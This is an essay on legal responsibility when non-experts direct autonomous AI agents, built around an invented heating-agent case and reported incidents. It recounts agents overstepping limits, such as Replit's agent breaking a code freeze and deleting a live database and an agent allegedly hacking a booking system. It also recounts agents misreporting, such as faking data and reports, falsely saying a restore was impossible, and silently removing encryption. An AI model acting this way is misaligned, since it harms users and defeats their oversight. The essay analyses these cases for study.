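# Who is responsible when a non-expert directs an autonomous AI agent

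## The parties, the harms and the kinds of legal responsibility

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal from a person and then chooses and takes steps toward it, using tools such as a web browser, files or a payment account. Companies now sell agents that write software, draft legal papers, book travel and adjust building controls, and many of their customers could not do the work themselves. When an agent injures someone or damages something, a court, an insurer or a legislator has to decide who pays. The usual candidates are the company that built the underlying model, the business that turned the model into a product, and the person who gave the agent its job.

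The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, points out in *AI and the Law* (2025) that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute an AI agent. It adds that any legal responsibility must therefore fall on a person or a company. If no person or company is responsible, lawyers speak of a "liability gap".

Most of the rules a court would apply are much older than AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding statement on AI harms under the private law of England and Wales. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the panel concluded that existing law can largely deal with these harms without a special regime for AI. Victims in the United States, where Congress has moved slowly, also rely for now on suits under existing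 law.

### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A chatbot can advise a person on how to lower a heating bill, but an agent with access to the heating controls can change the settings itself. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares language models to "copilots", which produce content on request, and agents to "autopilots", which act on the user's behalf. The Law Commission gives the example of an agent told to plan and book a holiday within a budget. The agent would break the goal into steps, reserve the flights and hotel through a browser, and save the boarding passes.

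What an agent can damage depends on its tools. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. An agent with only the first two kinds can mislead its user, but it cannot delete a database. The third kind rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, although a tool can be downloaded without an agent ever running it, and about 90% of the downloads were for software and other IT work. An agent that controls heating is therefore still unusual, though the trend is toward agents that can act in this way.

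*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, treats words such as "choose" as shorthand for computation and does not attribute intention to the agents. This matters in law because nobody can blame a loss on an agent's bad motives.

Early in 2026, agents could reliably finish coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, according to the second International AI Safety Report, quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026). By December they were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they were still unpredictable. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer.

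### Giving an order without knowing how the work is done

Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, which arises when one person hands work to another who knows more about it. Kolt applies it to AI, using the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website from an investment of $100,000. The instruction specifies little beyond the goal. It leaves open which websites the agent may use, when it should ask the user for consent and whether it may pass part of the job to another agent. The user may never learn what the agent decided on these points.

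People have always delegated work they could not judge. Someone who hires a heating engineer, for example, usually cannot check the engineer's calculations. But the engineer has training, a reputation and very often insurance, and can be taken to court if the work goes wrong. When an AI agent replaces the engineer, no skilled person answers for the work, and the person directing the agent lacks the engineer's skill. A victim in England also cannot treat the agent as the user's employee. According to SCL's summary of the Taskforce's view, nobody can be vicariously liable for the acts of an AI system in the way that an employer is liable for the wrongs of staff.

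Non-experts can now use AI agents without much setup. Staufer and colleagues included in their index only agents that work off the shelf, with minimal configuration and no software engineering expertise. One agent may also spread a task across thousands of subagents, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Farrar (2026) in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*. By the end, no human can easily reconstruct who or what decided each step.

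A non-expert is someone who lacks the skill normally required for the task they give an agent, whatever other skills they have. For example, a barrister who tells an agent to redesign a wiring plan is a non-expert.

### The landlord and the heating agent

An invented case can illustrate the argument. A landlord with no engineering skill owns a block of flats in England. The landlord buys an agent from a building-software firm, connects it to the heating controls and tells it to cut the block's heating costs. The firm wrote the agent's standing instructions and built its link to the controls. The agent runs on a general-purpose model that another company trained.

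The agent raises the upper temperature limit on the hot-water tank to store more heat at night, when electricity is cheaper. The bills fall, but the tap water is now hot enough to burn, and it scalds a tenant, whose loss comes to 200,000 pounds. The heat also makes a joint in the old pipework fail, and the leak floods a shop below, which loses 50,000 pounds. The shop belongs to someone else and has no contract with the landlord.

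Before changing that limit, a heating engineer would have checked whether the taps had valves that mix in cold water and whether the pipes could withstand the heat. The landlord did not know there was anything to check. The agent may have shown the landlord a plain warning, a line of technical text or nothing beforehand, and much of the landlord's share of the blame will depend on which it was.

### Developer, deployer and user

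The developer is the company that builds the underlying model or system. The deployer is the business that configures an agent and offers it to others, or has its own staff use it. The user is the person who gives the agent its goal and permissions. In the example, the developer is the model company, the deployer is the building-software firm and the user is the landlord.

Commentators and legislators commonly assume this chain. Srinivasan (2026) notes that California built it into a statute, AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026. The statute bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A claimant must still show why a particular defendant should pay.

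Real chains are often longer. The Law Commission lists separate steps for collecting data, training a model, building software around it, adapting it to a special task, testing it, releasing it and monitoring it. A different company may carry out each step, and a cloud provider may host the result. Three roles are enough for the landlord's case, provided that a court can examine the companies behind them when the facts require it.

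The EU AI Act uses "deployer" in a different and wider sense. Article 3 defines a deployer as any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. An earlier text of the Act defined "user" in nearly the same words (Yesiltuna 2026). If the block were in Dublin, the landlord would be a deployer under the Act, because letting flats is a business. A homeowner who ran the same agent on their own boiler would not be.

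| Party in the example | Role | Term in the EU AI Act | What the party controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Developer | Provider | Training and testing of the model |
| Building-software firm | Deployer | Provider (a "downstream provider", which builds a model into its own system) | The agent's instructions, tools and limits |
| Landlord | User | Deployer | The task, the permissions and the choice of building |

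One party can hold two roles. OpenAI built the model behind ChatGPT Agent and also runs the product, so it is both developer and deployer. A landlord who sets up an agent for a caretaker to use is a deployer. If the landlord also gives the agent instructions, the landlord is a user too.

Roles can also change. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider is then no longer treated as the provider of that system, though it must normally supply documentation and disclose known ways in which the system fails. These regulatory duties do not settle who compensates a victim, but they show why a label in a contract or brochure is a poor guide to what a company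 did.

### Civil, criminal and regulatory responsibility

Civil responsibility means answering to the victim. The tenant sues, a judge decides whether the claim is more likely than not true (in England, the "balance of probabilities"), and a defendant who loses usually pays damages.

Criminal responsibility means answering to the state, which prosecutes and may punish. An English prosecutor has to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, and most offences require a guilty state of mind, such as knowledge or recklessness. That requirement is hard to apply when an AI agent carries out the act. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors unsupervised and starts making false statements because they sell better. English law makes it an offence to induce investment by knowingly or recklessly making false statements. No employee read the messages, and the company may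 not have recognised that particular risk, so perhaps nobody has committed the offence.

Regulatory responsibility means answering to a public authority that enforces rules of conduct, typically with fines or orders. The EU AI Act is the best-known example for AI. A breach can cost a company a lot of money without compensating the person it harmed. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* notes that the Act does not deal with private liability, and that the European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI liability directive.

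A single accident can lead to all three. The tenant and the shop need the civil kind, since they want their 250,000 pounds back.

### Negligence, strict liability, product liability and contract

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In England the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care (the level of care and skill the court expects) and thereby caused the harm. Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct and that harm of that kind was reasonably foreseeable.

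Arguing that a harm was unforeseeable is a weaker defence than it may seem for anyone connected with an unpredictable machine. The Law Commission gives the example of a cleaning robot that passes a huge number of safety trials and then, for reasons nobody can discover, injures an infant. The makers might argue that nobody could have foreseen the injury, but in English law even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the exact mechanism need not be. It is foreseeable that a robot that shares rooms with infants might hurt one. By the same reasoning, it is foreseeable that software that controls hot water might burn somebody, even if nobody thought of the night tariff. The makers have a better defence if they took every reasonable precaution, because then they were not careless, and the infant's family may recover nothing in negligence.

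It is also hard to prove that better training or testing would have prevented the harm if nobody knows why the system acted as it did. The American law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts can sometimes avoid this inquiry. When an autonomous car runs a red light, for example, a court may reasonably infer fault from that fact alone.

Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, so a defendant may have to pay even after doing everything a sensible company would do. This helps victims, but Ryan Calo of the University of Washington doubts that American courts would impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges regard the technology as socially useful.

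Product liability is the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by a defective product. It overlaps with the two kinds just described. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the English and Scottish textbook case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, the claim against the manufacturer was for negligence. Since the 1980s, European countries including the UK have also had a strict form, under which the claimant must prove a defect (a failure of safety) but not carelessness. The Law Commission says one purpose of this regime is to place responsibility on those in the supply chain best able to reduce the harm and insure against it.

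Strict liability may not be available in the landlord's case. SCL reports the Taskforce's view that the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 typically covers AI only when it is part of a tangible product, not pure software or most standalone AI services. The Act would probably cover a boiler sold with the agent built in, but probably not an agent that the landlord subscribes to online, even if both caused the same harm. The Law Commission is reviewing this regime. From December 2026, a new EU directive will make it easier to claim for harm caused by defective commercial software.

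Contractual responsibility is responsibility that a party takes on by agreement. The Taskforce expects contracts to remain the main way for companies to allocate AI risk among themselves, through warranties (promises about quality), indemnities (promises to cover another's loss) and caps on liability. The firm's terms might, for example, cap its liability to the landlord at a year's subscription fees. English courts will not always enforce such a cap, but it could settle much of the dispute between landlord and firm before any accident happens.

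### Why it matters who suffers the harm

The harm may fall on the user, a contracting party or a stranger. In *Liability for AI Agents*, an economic analysis of tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), Herbosch (2025) contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in the treatment. Unlike the driver, the patient had no chance to decline, and Herbosch argues that a sound liability regime has to allow for this difference in control.

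Suppose first that the landlord sues the firm over the damaged pipework. The landlord chose the agent, accepted the terms of sale and kept the savings. In England a court may also reduce the landlord's damages for contributory negligence, meaning the landlord's own share of the fault. Pinsent Masons, in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, quotes the Taskforce's examples, which include a user who ignores warnings or does not step in when errors first appear. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* adds that a court is less likely to find contributory negligence by a non-commercial user than by a commercial one. The landlord is a commercial user, but not an expert in plumbing.

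The shop's owner did not choose the agent, had no chance to read a warning and has no contract with anyone in the chain. A liability cap in the firm's contract with the landlord therefore does not protect the firm against a claim by the shop. The shop must base its claim on something other than contract, which in England will usually mean negligence. Any carelessness by the landlord does not count as the shop's own.

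The tenant's lease is a contract with the landlord. An English lease of a flat usually includes duties about the hot-water system, so the tenant may have a claim against the landlord without proving negligence. But the tenant, like the shop, has no contract with the firm or the model company. The same injury can therefore be an easy claim against one defendant and a hard claim against another, so a victim's position has to be worked out separately for each. An easy claim against a landlord with little money or insurance may not be worth much.

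### The difficulty

The landlord gave the order but could not judge the work. The model company built the system but did not choose the task or know about the building. The firm was closer to both the system and the building, but it did not train the model or inspect the pipes.

There is a good case for holding the landlord responsible first, because the landlord chose to use a machine instead of an engineer, kept the savings and exposed other people to the result. A rule that excused everyone who lacked skill would reward people for not acquiring any. But the firm was selling to people who lacked that skill. An article in Lawfare proposes that users' accountability should grow with their capacity to make informed decisions about deploying an agent. It also warns against always blaming developers, since an imperfect tool can still do a lot of good in suitable hands, and developers who expect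 to be held liable for every misuse may not release it. On that view, the landlord's responsibility depends largely on whether the landlord was told enough to make an informed decision.

There are also reasons to look first to the companies, which can test, set limits in advance and spread the cost of accidents across thousands of customers. The Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that an English court would hold a developer or deployer liable for an AI's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. It expects companies that build general-purpose models to be less exposed when the harm comes from a downstream use that they could not foresee or that others failed to test properly. This leaves the building-software firm in the weakest position of the three, since it knew that its agent would control hot water in buildings where people live. That does not settle how much of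 the 250,000 pounds the firm should bear.

Staufer and colleagues describe agents that businesses assemble on a platform from ready-made parts as joint products that neither the platform nor the business fully controls or can see into. The platform cannot anticipate every setting where the agent will be used, and the business cannot inspect the model. The Law Commission describes the same split in its example of a hospital diagnostic tool. The hospital can switch the tool off but had little say in its design, while a remote supplier of training data may have shaped its errors but has no contact with patients.

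Lawyers disagree about how far this leaves victims without a remedy. Herbosch thinks AI is, for legal purposes, mostly like other complicated products, and that targeted changes to tort law would be enough. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, thinks essential gaps remain, especially for model developers. The Law Commission accepts that gaps may appear but doubts that all of them need filling, because much harm already goes uncompensated when no human was at fault. Others would settle who is responsible by statute, before an accident happens. The think tank interface looks for lessons in the British law on self-driving cars, which protects a "user-in-charge" from criminal liability for the way the car drives itself.

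## Finding out what the user could notice, understand and stop

The landlord's share of the blame depends first on what the agent displayed, whether the landlord could understand it and how much time there was to act. An investigator can establish most of these facts before anyone argues about the standard of care.

### Collecting the record

The investigator starts with the user's exact instruction, because "cut the heating costs" leaves far more to the agent than "cut the heating costs, but leave the hot water alone". The investigator then checks the agent's permissions, which are the tools and controls it could use, and whether the user chose them or accepted the product's default settings. The investigator also needs every warning and every approval prompt (a request that the user confirm a step before the agent takes it), with the wording the user saw and the time the user took to answer.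 The last source is the product's activity log, which lists the files the agent read, the commands it ran and the results.

Few users hold all of this.

| Record | What it can settle | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | What the user asked for and ruled out | User and deployer |
| Deployer's standing instructions | Limits or goals that the user never saw | Deployer |
| Permissions | What the agent could reach, and who chose that | Deployer, though the user can often see the current settings |
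| Warnings and approval prompts | What the user had a chance to read and refuse | Deployer, though the user may have screenshots |
| Activity log | Which command caused the loss, and when | Deployer, with parts at the developer or a hosting company |
| Traces outside the agent | When the harm became visible | Whoever runs the affected system, such as the owner of the boiler controls |

In the heating case the landlord could produce the instruction and the bills, the building-software firm could produce most of the other evidence, and the tenant and the shop would start with none. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, notes that evidence of AI failures may also be in a deployer's internal logs, where the developer cannot see it. An English court can order a party, and sometimes someone outside the case, to disclose relevant documents. It cannot recover a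 log the firm has already deleted, so the tenant's solicitor would do well to ask the firm at once to preserve its logs.

After an accident, many users ask the agent why it acted as it did. The answer is weak evidence because a language model generates it as new text from the conversation so far and the wording of the question. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small software company. Its founder, Jer Crane, questioned the agent, and Futurism quotes part of the agent's reply as "I guessed instead of verifying". That may well be accurate, but an investigator would need the log to confirm it.

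Even a complete log may not show who caused a harm. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that when a person and an agent adjust to each other over a long task, nobody can reliably separate their contributions afterwards. Their example is a research report in which the agent chose some of the sources and shaped the structure. In such cases, they would use strict or no-fault liability instead of asking who caused the harm. The argument is strongest for long joint projects. A deleted database or a changed temperature limit can usually be traced to a single timestamped command, and an investigator can see whether the agent or the user issued it, though it may be harder to tell which earlier message led to it.

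### What to ask of the record

Once the investigator has the record, they can ask whether the user would have recognised a bad result, whether the user had a chance to intervene, and whether a skilled person would have caught the error.

Whether a user could recognize a problem depends on how the result looks to someone without the relevant skill. The landlord saw a lower bill, and a safe saving would have looked the same. The controls may also have displayed the new tank temperature, but that would help only someone who knew which temperatures are dangerous. A tenant's complaint about scalding taps, however, takes no engineering knowledge to understand. If the landlord received one a week before the injury, their position would be much worse.

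A user has a chance to intervene when they can refuse, pause or reverse a step. They have to know about the chance and have enough time to act on it. An approval prompt counts if it appears before the agent acts. The landlord could in theory have intervened during the hours the tank was heating up, but was probably asleep and had no reason to look.

Comparing the user with a skilled person tests whether the user's lack of skill made a difference. If a heating engineer watching the same screen would have stopped the agent, the landlord's ignorance helped cause the injury. If the engineer would also have approved the change, a claimant would have to find some other fault, such as the decision to connect the agent to the hot water system at all.

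### How Replit's agent deleted a live database

Replit sells a service that hosts software and writes it from plain-English instructions, a practice known as "vibe coding". In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application for SaaStr, the community he founded for software entrepreneurs. After about nine days, Replit's agent deleted the application's live database. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

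Accounts of Lemkin's skill differ. Fortune (2025) calls him a software engineer, while TechTarget calls him an investor. A later article on his own site, SaaStr, describes building more than ten applications without writing traditional code. That makes him a non-expert in software engineering, though he knew the software business far better than most of Replit's customers would.

Lemkin had declared a "code freeze", an order that nothing should change, and SaaStr says he repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent had direct access to the live data while it was still building the application. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Replit used the same database for previews, testing and live use at the time. Lemkin had not asked for that arrangement, and SaaStr admits in its article that nobody there had imagined it. Replit had been telling customers that they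 needed no special skill. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes its slogan, "The safest place for vibe coding", and its promotion of a customer "with 0 coding skills" who had saved his company $145,000.

Lemkin posted screenshots of the agent's messages, but The Stack notes that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Replit would have been able to check both. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not publicly dispute Lemkin's main point, and wrote that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. The Stack also reports that the agent ran on two of Anthropic's models, which makes Anthropic the developer, Replit the deployer and Lemkin the user.

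Lemkin recognised the bad result as soon as he saw it, since a non-expert can tell that a database is empty. He also had some warning, as The Register reports that before the deletion he had complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and false reports. An opponent in court would ask why he left such a tool connected to real records. His best answer is that he did not know it was connected to them in that way.

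Lemkin had almost no chance to stop the deletion itself. He had tried to stop the agent by declaring a code freeze, but the freeze was only a written instruction to the language model, and nothing in the product enforced it. Two days later he declared another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds. SaaStr adds that Replit offered no mode in which a user could discuss plans with the agent without letting it change anything.

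Lemkin had more room to act after the data was lost. The agent wrote that Replit could not restore the database, and he believed this at first. The Register reports that the restore function then worked, while Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually. The Stack blames him for not reading the manual, since Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reversed database changes. The criticism has some merit, and Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge a claim like the agent's. But Masad explained that the agent lacked access to the right internal documents, and it is not obviously careless to ask a product's own assistant whether the product can undo a mistake. A less persistent user might have given up on the data.

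A professional engineer would probably have avoided the loss, mainly through choices made before the work began. Separating test data from live data and keeping a separate backup are basic practices. An engineer would also have known that a written request does not prevent an agent from changing a database. But at the moment of deletion, an engineer watching the screen could have done little more than Lemkin to stop it, because the agent did not ask first.

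Within days Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically. Its current guide, *Development and production*, explains that a published application now gets its own live database. The change shows that Replit could install, for every customer at once, a safeguard that each customer would otherwise have had to know about. It does not prove that Replit was at fault, because a company can improve a product without having been careless before.

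### Less skilled users and faster agents in 2026

A clearer example of an unskilled user is the medical practice that Brunner (2026) describes visiting in *An AI Vibe Coding Horror Story*. Inspired by a video about how easily anyone can now build software, the practice had used a coding agent to make its own patient-management system, imported its existing patient data and published the system on the internet.

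Here the agent did what the user wanted, and the request itself was dangerous. To the staff, a system that opened and displayed their patients' records would have looked finished. Nothing forced them to publish on a particular day, so they had time to check it, but they had no reason to think they needed to. Anyone used to handling medical records would have asked before publication who else could open them. Brunner tells the story as a patient, and the practice or its software supplier would have the most useful evidence, which is whether the agent displayed a warning and how it was worded. A plain notice that strangers might be able to read the records would shift much of the blame to the practice, but a line about "authentication middleware" would not.

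Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with tools from Replit and three other companies. About 5,000 of them, or a little over 1%, contained sensitive corporate data, and Axios links the problem to employees who have no engineering or security training. We can't tell from this count how many of the people who built those 5,000 items had ignored a warning. wiwi's *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (2026) quotes Red Access's chief executive as saying that the applications were open to the public by default. If so, many users exposed their data by not changing a setting.

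The same Chinese commentary describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder says he wrote none of its code. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found that anyone could read and change its database, which held 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses. Since outside specialists found the fault, one hired by the founder could presumably have found it too.

In other cases, the agent acted too fast for the user to stop it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* recounts how PocketOS lost its database and backups in nine seconds, through a single call to its hosting company. Crane says he had configured the agent with explicit safety rules. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a developer who allegedly lost more than 460 files a second. Nobody can supervise an agent at that pace, with or without training. *An AI agent destroyed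 this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar loss by an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, so neither unskilled users nor the companies can simply blame such losses on the user's ignorance.

People may need no skill to recognise everyday losses. The AI Incident Database's *Claude Cowork Allegedly Deleted Folder Containing 15 Years of Family Photos* records the case of Nick Davidov, an investor who asked an agent to tidy his wife's desktop and delete temporary files. The agent allegedly deleted the family photographs as well. Anyone would notice that the photographs had gone, but Davidov got them back only because another company, Apple, had a copy and its support staff helped him.

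### Whether lay people can use good advice

Incidents show what can go wrong, but experiments can help show how often it does and how an ordinary person would have done in the same position. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested whether people without medical training make better decisions with a language model.

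Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and assigned them at random to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever its members would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant answered for up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers.

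Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

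The conversations suggest why. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them closely and found that in 16 the user's first message left out information the model needed. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, but users often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers. Users were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking the good suggestions from the bad. Two users described very similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Neither could have noticed the inconsistency from their own conversation. A few participants steered the model away from its mistakes.

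In a dispute about fault, the study makes it hard for a company to argue that a model's good test results mean lay users will correct its errors. Neither exam-style benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted the failures. The study cannot show whether a particular user was careful or careless. Its participants were playing a role, with no pain and nothing at stake. The models date from 2024 and only gave advice. An agent that reads the boiler's sensors itself depends less on what the user remembers to mention, but it may act without offering the user a list of suggestions to choose from.

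### What people miss in AI-written code

Software offers a closer parallel to agents, since the user ends up with a product that runs and has to decide whether to trust it. The early experiments tested people who could already program. In a 2022 study at Stanford, Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. The assisted group wrote less secure code but was more likely to believe its code was secure. In a 2023 study of 58 students writing in C, Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues found a smaller effect: students with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. The assistants in both studies suggested code for a programmer to accept or change, and today's agents are far more capable, so the bug rates are out of date. The finding about misplaced confidence still matters for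 fault, because a user who believes a product is safe has no reason to look for help.

*Bad Vibes*, from the campaign group Privacy International, describes a more recent test in which an experienced programmer and a novice used current coding tools. The first version of the experienced programmer's messaging application sent messages without encryption. When asked to add encryption, the agent invented its own method instead of using the established one. As the programmer kept raising problems, the agent removed the encryption without saying so, and the application still appeared to work. The same programmer also built a health application with an agent. It stored passwords without a standard protection and let administrators see users' aggregated data by default.

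The novice built a simpler site, where people could log in and review hiking trails. The agent's explanations were either vague or full of jargon, and it did not readily admit a mistake, even when asked directly. Privacy International concludes that a non-expert cannot meaningfully audit a large body of code that an agent writes in minutes.

The exercise had two people, four projects and no comparison group, so it cannot give a failure rate. It does show that the user would not have recognised one kind of defect, missing encryption, because the screen looked the same with or without it. A skilled person would have caught it, since the programmer did. But the programmer had set out to look for flaws, and a busy professional might have missed some of them.

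### How often users approve, interrupt and correct

Approval prompts are the most common answer to the worry that users cannot stop an agent. Until recently Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic's earlier figure, cited in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, was 93%.

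Most of the commands are harmless, and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Anthropic ran a more revealing test using only dangerous commands. Hyrax reports that the human testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while a classifier, a separate program that checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 (89%).

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual prompts. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual prompts by reflex. Some of those rejections must come from users who changed their minds or wanted something different. Still, a plan is written in ordinary language and arrives once, before the work starts, so reviewing it is probably when a non-expert can contribute most.

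Users can also interrupt an agent while it works. In a study of its own users, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let more of the agent's actions through without approving each one. New users let all actions through this way in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble.

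"Experienced" here means having used the product a lot. A landlord could run a heating agent for a hundred sessions and learn a lot about the agent but nothing about pipes. A higher rate of interruption also doesn't show that people interrupted at the right moments.

For a court, a company's figures across all its users are mainly evidence of what the company knew. If testers stop about one dangerous command in seven, the company cannot expect a click on "approve" to be much of a safeguard. The log of one user's clicks is better evidence about that user. Forty approvals in a minute suggest that the user did not read them, while a two-minute pause before a risky step suggests that the user tried to understand it. Neither would show that the user could have understood the prompt. If the firm's agent had asked the landlord to approve "set DHW max = 75", the landlord's click would prove little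 more than that the landlord saw those characters.

Approval prompts are also becoming rarer. Hightower (2026) reports that since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in "auto mode", in which the classifier decides on most commands instead of the user. Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three commands in a row or twenty in a session. Gomes and McPeak say Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar feature for the same reason, because people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them. An investigator will therefore find fewer commands that a user approved and more that the developer's software allowed.

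### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. In Anthropic's test, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this effect "approval fatigue".

Users stop checking prompts carefully partly because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose one prompt in 200 is dangerous and a user needs half a minute to read each one properly. Finding a dangerous prompt then takes 100 minutes of reading on average. If the next version of the agent is ten times as reliable, it takes more than sixteen hours. As the agent improves, users must do more checking to find each error, and stopping looks more reasonable.

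Automation bias and vigilance decrement make problems even harder for a user to notice. Automation bias is the habit of trusting a machine even against contrary evidence. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which people in a simulated fire followed a robot guide that had malfunctioned earlier instead of taking a clearly marked exit. Vigilance decrement is the gradual loss of the ability to spot problems during passive watching. Htin's example is the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned. Non-experts are unlikely to do better than those professional pilots.

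Htin concludes that the law should not demand attention that people cannot sustain, and warns that the person nearest the machine becomes a "liability sponge", absorbing blame for a badly designed system. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian whom its software had failed to classify correctly. Its safety driver was streaming a television programme at the time. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

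The example only partly supports Htin. Boredom was predictable, and Uber could have designed the job around it, but the driver had also accepted a paid job watching the road, which the landlord never did. For ordinary users of agents, the evidence on complacency counts mostly against companies whose only safeguard is the user's constant attention. British automated-vehicle law has to deal with the same weakness when a car signals someone to take over.

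It does not clear the user of everything. A person who knows that their attention will fade can decide in advance which files or controls the agent may touch, how much it may spend and whether to keep a copy of the data elsewhere. An investigator should examine these early choices closely, because they depend much less on vigilance than approvals do. They do require some idea of what might go wrong, which the product can make easier or harder to foresee. If a setup screen had asked the landlord whether the agent might change the hot-water temperature, and explained that hot water can scald, any adult would have understood the decision.

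### When an expert would not have helped

The comparison with a skilled supervisor depends on skilled supervision being effective, but on some tasks it adds little. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and did worse than the AI alone in both cases. In another, doctors who used a language model made only marginally better diagnoses than those who did not, and the model alone again beat both groups. The AI in these studies gave diagnostic opinions and took no action, but they show that a qualified person can fail to improve a good system's results, or even make them worse.

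The test of dangerous commands supports the same conclusion for agents. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. If human reviewers had then looked at those 116 and caught the same share as before, they would have stopped about 16, but with a great many interruptions. Htin gives a starker case, a hospital tool that a developer built to find tumours doctors cannot see, so doctors cannot verify its findings by eye.

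If hiring an expert to watch the agent would not have prevented the harm, the user's lack of skill is irrelevant to the argument about supervision. The user may even have been sensible to choose the agent, if it makes fewer serious mistakes than the available professionals.

But an agent that beats experts on average can still make a mistake that almost any expert would have avoided, and this is especially likely when it lacks information that a person on the spot would have. The heating agent may have predicted electricity prices better than any engineer, but it could not see the old joint in the pipework or check the taps. The investigator should therefore ask whether a skilled person with access to the building and the usual time for such a job would have caught this error. In the landlord's case the answer is very probably yes, because an engineer would have inspected the pipes.

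## Judging the user: what the law expects of someone without the skill

Whether the landlord's lack of engineering knowledge is an excuse depends on the standard of care. English, Irish, Australian and American courts have long taken much the same approach, comparing a defendant with a competent person doing the same activity rather than with other beginners. With an AI agent, it is hard to decide what the activity was, because the landlord typed one sentence and the agent did the rest.

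A user can be at fault for taking on a job that an unskilled person should not attempt, choosing an unsuitable agent, giving it careless instructions or permissions, or accepting its work unchecked. Someone who chose a suitable agent may still have given it access to the wrong controls, so a court has to look at each step separately.

### Why inexperience is rarely an excuse

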